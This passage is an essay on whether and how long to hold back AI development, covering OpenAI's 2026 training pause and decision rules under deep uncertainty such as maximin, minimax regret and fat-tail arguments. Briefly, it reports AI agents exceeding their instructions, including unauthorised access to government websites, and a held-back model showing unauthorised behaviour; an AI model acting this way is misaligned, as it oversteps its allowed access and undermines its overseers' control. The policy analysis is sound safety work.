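Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He prefers rules that block a model until its safeguards are good enough, because they give companies a reason to improve safety. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research. Such limits slow progress even without the reliable safety tests that Amodei's approach requires.

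They also disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far more than the US lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

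### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them.

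The pause came after existing safeguards did not always keep agents within their instructions, and OpenAI made resuming depend on better safeguards. But pausing only after misbehaviour has happened works only if people can recover from the first serious failure. Faster progress makes recovery less likely, because a model can gain more ability between one warning and the next.

Some of OpenAI's other triggers take effect earlier. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Beaumont reports that in late September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

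OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI accepts that AI is not yet understood well enough for equally rigorous ones. Such a rule would make continuing depend on evidence, which the option-value argument supports. To cover a takeoff, the safety case would also have to include an estimate of how much the new model will speed up development of the next one.

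### Reporting generation times

Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These times can be calculated from dates, so they are easier to measure than capability, which requires an agreed scale of intelligence. They also directly affect how explosive growth could become.

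How often companies report would matter. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the last. After any round, all the remaining rounds together take only as long as the round that just ended, so a regulator who has seen rounds of twelve, six and three months has three months left. If each round is instead only a tenth shorter than the last, the rounds after the first take another nine years. If companies report at the end of each round, two reports would be enough to tell these patterns apart, but annual reports could miss most of the first pattern.

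Companies would also need to report the gains in each round, because short rounds alone do not cause an explosion. Regulators would have to define when a round starts and ends. Companies train several models at once and improve them between releases, so a company that wanted to appear slow could choose dates that made its rounds look longer.

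## Choosing without reliable probabilities

The threshold for proceeding is hard to use when the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty and have proposed several rules for it.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction. People can calculate the odds in roulette, but not the odds of a given copper price twenty years from now. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a middle case, bounded uncertainty, in which people know only the range a probability lies in. A range of 1.99% to 2% is almost the same as risk, while 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty. The range of 10% to 90% for the probability of a binding limit is much closer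 to pure uncertainty than to risk.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat known and unknown odds differently. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Offered a choice between $100 for drawing a red ball and $100 for drawing a black one, most people bet on red. Offered a choice between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely, so no single probability for black fits both. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

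Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman thought that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that one could also infer such probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. A probability inferred from a choice may still be a poor basis for policy.

### Four rules

Suppose proceeding with AI brings a benefit of 10 but also, if no limit binds, a 20% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 250. If no limit binds, proceeding has an average payoff of 10 − 0.2 × 250 = −40. For now, assume holding back is worth zero whether or not a limit binds.

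| | A limit binds | No limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −40 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the highest worst-case payoff. Here that is holding back, since a worst case of 0 is better than one of −40.

Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better one could have done. Holding back when a limit binds misses a gain of 10, while proceeding when none binds leaves one 40 worse off than necessary. Holding back is therefore again the choice.

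The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. If the best payoff has weight a, proceeding scores 10a − 40(1−a), which is above zero only if a is more than 80%.

The last rule is to calculate expected utility for every probability in the range. If p is the probability that a limit binds, proceeding is worth 50p − 40. That is −35 when p is 10% and +5 when p is 90%, so the range does not determine whether to proceed. A government that used the most pessimistic probability would hold back.

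In this example, Hurwicz's rule and expected utility have the same cut-off of 80%, but the probability p is a belief that could change with new evidence, whereas a reflects the decision-maker's temperament.

The rules come apart when the loss is smaller and converge when it is larger.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz: weight on the best case needed to proceed | Expected utility, p from 10% to 90% |
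|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Hold back | Proceed | 33% | Proceed if p is above 33% |
| 250 | Hold back | Hold back | 80% | Proceed if p is above 80% |
| 10,000 | Hold back | Hold back | 99.5% | Hold back |

In the first row, proceeding without a limit leads to an average loss of 5. Maximin requires giving up a possible gain of 10 to avoid that loss, which seems too cautious. Sunstein gives a more extreme example, in which maximin requires banning a technology that might bring in $2 billion a year because it might instead lose $10 million. Minimax regret avoids this mistake by counting missed benefits.

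There is disagreement about whether minimax regret or maximin is the more precautionary rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a dying lake that a chemical might save, though it would harm the animals that drink from it. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the worst regret is losing a lake that people could have saved. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is that the chemical poisons the animals and the lake dies anyway.

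Once the loss is more than 500, or 50 times the benefit, holding back is the better choice at every probability between 10% and 90%. Only an extreme optimist would then proceed under Hurwicz's rule. Sunstein recommends a similar check, breakeven analysis, to regulators who know only a range of possible values. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they can adopt it without a more precise estimate, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

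The average of −40 hides another flaw in maximin. Suppose holding back cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 1%. The worst single outcome of holding back is then −250, while the worst of proceeding is −240, because the benefit of 10 arrives before the disaster. Maximin would then recommend proceeding, although this makes a catastrophe twenty times as likely. A rule that ignores probabilities is of little use when no policy can remove the danger entirely.

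### Gardiner's conditions

The precautionary principle is the legal and political relative of maximin. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state when a stronger version, based on maximin, is reasonable. He adapted conditions that John Rawls had given for using maximin to choose principles of justice:

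1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. People care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The option that maximin rejects has an unacceptable possible outcome.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or earns you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

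AI meets the first condition fairly well, because estimates of the chance of a limit and of a catastrophe vary widely. It also meets the third, since human extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The fourth rules out precautions against what Hopster calls "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". A rapid takeoff is not fanciful in this sense, since many of the researchers who build these systems take it seriously.

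The second condition is difficult because the possible gains from AI include cures for most diseases, which most people care about. One interpretation of the condition is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. But many of the gains are lives saved, and it is hard to see why those should count for nothing against the lives lost in a bad outcome.

The answer also depends on whether holding back means a permanent ban or a limited delay. A ban would give up all the gains, so it fails the condition. A delay of a year or two would give up much less, because most of the benefits would still arrive. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a limited delay much better than a ban. The principle also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a minimum outcome, and a single company cannot guarantee one by holding back while its rivals continue.

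*There is no core to precaution* argues, in reply to Gardiner, that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. For AI, Gardiner's conditions are more useful as questions to ask than as a pass-or-fail test.

### When caution is also dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection is that precaution can be as risky as the thing it guards against. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A government that holds AI back may leave diseases uncured or let a more careless country build the technology first.

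The choice in this example depends on whether holding back would actually lower the danger. Suppose instead that if the government holds back and no limit binds, there is a 25% chance that a rival causes the same catastrophe. Holding back is then worth −62.5 if no limit binds, compared with −40 for proceeding. Proceeding is now better whether or not a limit binds, so it is the best choice under all four rules.

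Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. Most formulations apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. With asbestos, for example, regulators waited for proof and many people died as a result. A sensible principle would compare the dangers on both sides, and Sunstein's own *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes one for the worst cases.

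Sunstein's later work is closer to Gardiner's than the original objection suggests. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. In 2024 he reduced the decision to how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what we would lose by avoiding it. He thinks that removing every worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He also warns that a society that spends heavily on one uncertain catastrophe may have nothing left for harms it knows are coming. Yet he considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn.

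*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes, even when their probabilities are known, is a better basis for precaution than the dislike of unknown odds illustrated by Ellsberg's urn. This basis is more convincing for AI, because the danger would be no more acceptable if researchers established that the chance of extinction was exactly 10%.

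### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can go badly wrong when nobody knows how likely the most extreme outcomes are. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the future growth of consumption follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the width of the curve from limited data.
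2. The true curve may be wider than it looks, so extreme outcomes are more likely than the best estimate implies. Their probability falls slowly with distance from the middle, which statisticians call a fat tail.
3. As people approach starvation, each remaining unit of consumption becomes far more valuable to them. In Weitzman's model, this value rises faster than the probability falls.
4. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and the analysis gives no usable answer.

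More data narrow the estimate but never remove the problem, because most observations come from the middle of the distribution and few from its tails. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

An analyst can get a finite answer by capping how bad a catastrophe can be, but then the answer depends on the cap. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance that life ends. If civilisation's value per person is 1,000 times a year's consumption, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove that chance. If the multiple is only 100, the same formula gives 33%, and nobody knows which multiple is right.

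William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 10%, a loss of 100 has 1%, a loss of 1,000 has 0.1%, and so on. Each step adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows forever. If the probability instead falls a hundredfold at each step, to 0.1% and then 0.001%, the total never exceeds about 1.11. Both tails are fat, but the analysis still works with the second because the expected loss is finite.

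The theorem also requires that the harm become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a strike were 10 to the power of minus a million. The theorem doesn't include policies either, and if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability would not affect what to do. Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that severe declines were fairly common, but that the tail of the distribution was not fat enough to produce the dismal result.

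Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, but his historical test can't be applied to AI because there have been no takeoffs to count. Weitzman's more modest point still holds. We can learn little about the extremes from measurements of today's self-improvement loop, so a plan based only on the central estimate leaves out much of the danger. Weitzman concedes that his theorem does not show how much insurance to buy. Both economists mention AI in passing, Weitzman by listing "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes, though he thought climate change more critical, and Nordhaus by listing "robotic enslavement".

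### The charge of fanaticism

A sceptic may object that this reasoning lets a sufficiently terrible story justify any sacrifice. Bostrom (2009) turns this worry into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger with no weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

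The trick works without infinite rewards because the mugger can always raise the promised reward by more than Pascal's doubts reduce its probability. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with the tiny chance that an everyday action, such as buying a stranger a pint, affects the long-term future of humanity.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks any nonzero chance of a good, however small, above a modest good that is certain, as long as the uncertain good is large enough. Most of them consider this a defect. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse. One of its arguments starts with a trade most people would accept, a slightly lower chance of success for a vastly larger benefit. Suppose each trade multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the benefit by a million. Starting from certainty, the chance falls to one in a billion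 after about 2,060 trades. Anyone who accepts every trade and has consistent preferences must prefer this final gamble to the original certainty. Avoiding that conclusion means refusing at least one trade that looks excellent on its own.

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much value can count. But then extra value counts for less the more the world already contains, so a decision today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

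Wilkinson's arguments are strong enough that nobody can dismiss fanaticism as a simple mistake. But the case for caution about AI does not depend on them, because the probabilities are much larger than the tiny ones that fanaticism concerns. If a limit is 90% likely to bind, and the chance of a catastrophe without one is 20%, the overall risk is 2%. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. For the 8 billion people alive today, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths.

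If the probability of a disaster that kills everyone is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths. Justifying large sacrifices would then require counting an astronomical number of future lives, and the conclusion would depend almost entirely on that number. Nobody could tell whether the probability was one in a billion or one in a trillion, or whether the precaution had an equally small chance of causing the disaster. If the probability is several per cent, errors of this kind are too small to matter, and people who care only about those now alive have enough reason to act.

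The charge can still apply to particular decisions. It depends on how much a choice changes the risk, and one person's choice may change it very little even when the total risk is large. Some arguments about AI also multiply a tiny reduction in risk by an astronomical number of future lives, and these need a defence like Wilkinson's. A government considering a policy that would cut the 20% risk to 15% does not need that defence, because even if a limit is 90% likely to bind, the policy lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, which means 40 million fewer expected deaths.

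### How long to hold back

If a catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as the benefit is good, and holding back would remove most of the danger, all these approaches lead to similar advice. A government should not proceed merely because of an unproven limit, even one it thinks quite likely, since it can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo an extinction.

None of this determines how long a delay should last. Suppose the government in the original example can proceed after any number of years. Each year of waiting subtracts 0.3, or 3% of the benefit, while safety research reduces the 20% chance of catastrophe.

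| Rule | Best delay if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year | Best delay if research halves the risk each year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, limit 90% likely | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Expected utility, limit 50% likely | 21 years | 6 years |
| Maximin | Never proceed | 7 years |

Some delay is worthwhile in every case, even when a limit is 90% likely, but its length ranges from a few years to forever. The speed of safety research matters as much as the choice of rule. If research achieved nothing, waiting would only do harm, and the choice would again be between proceeding at once and never proceeding.
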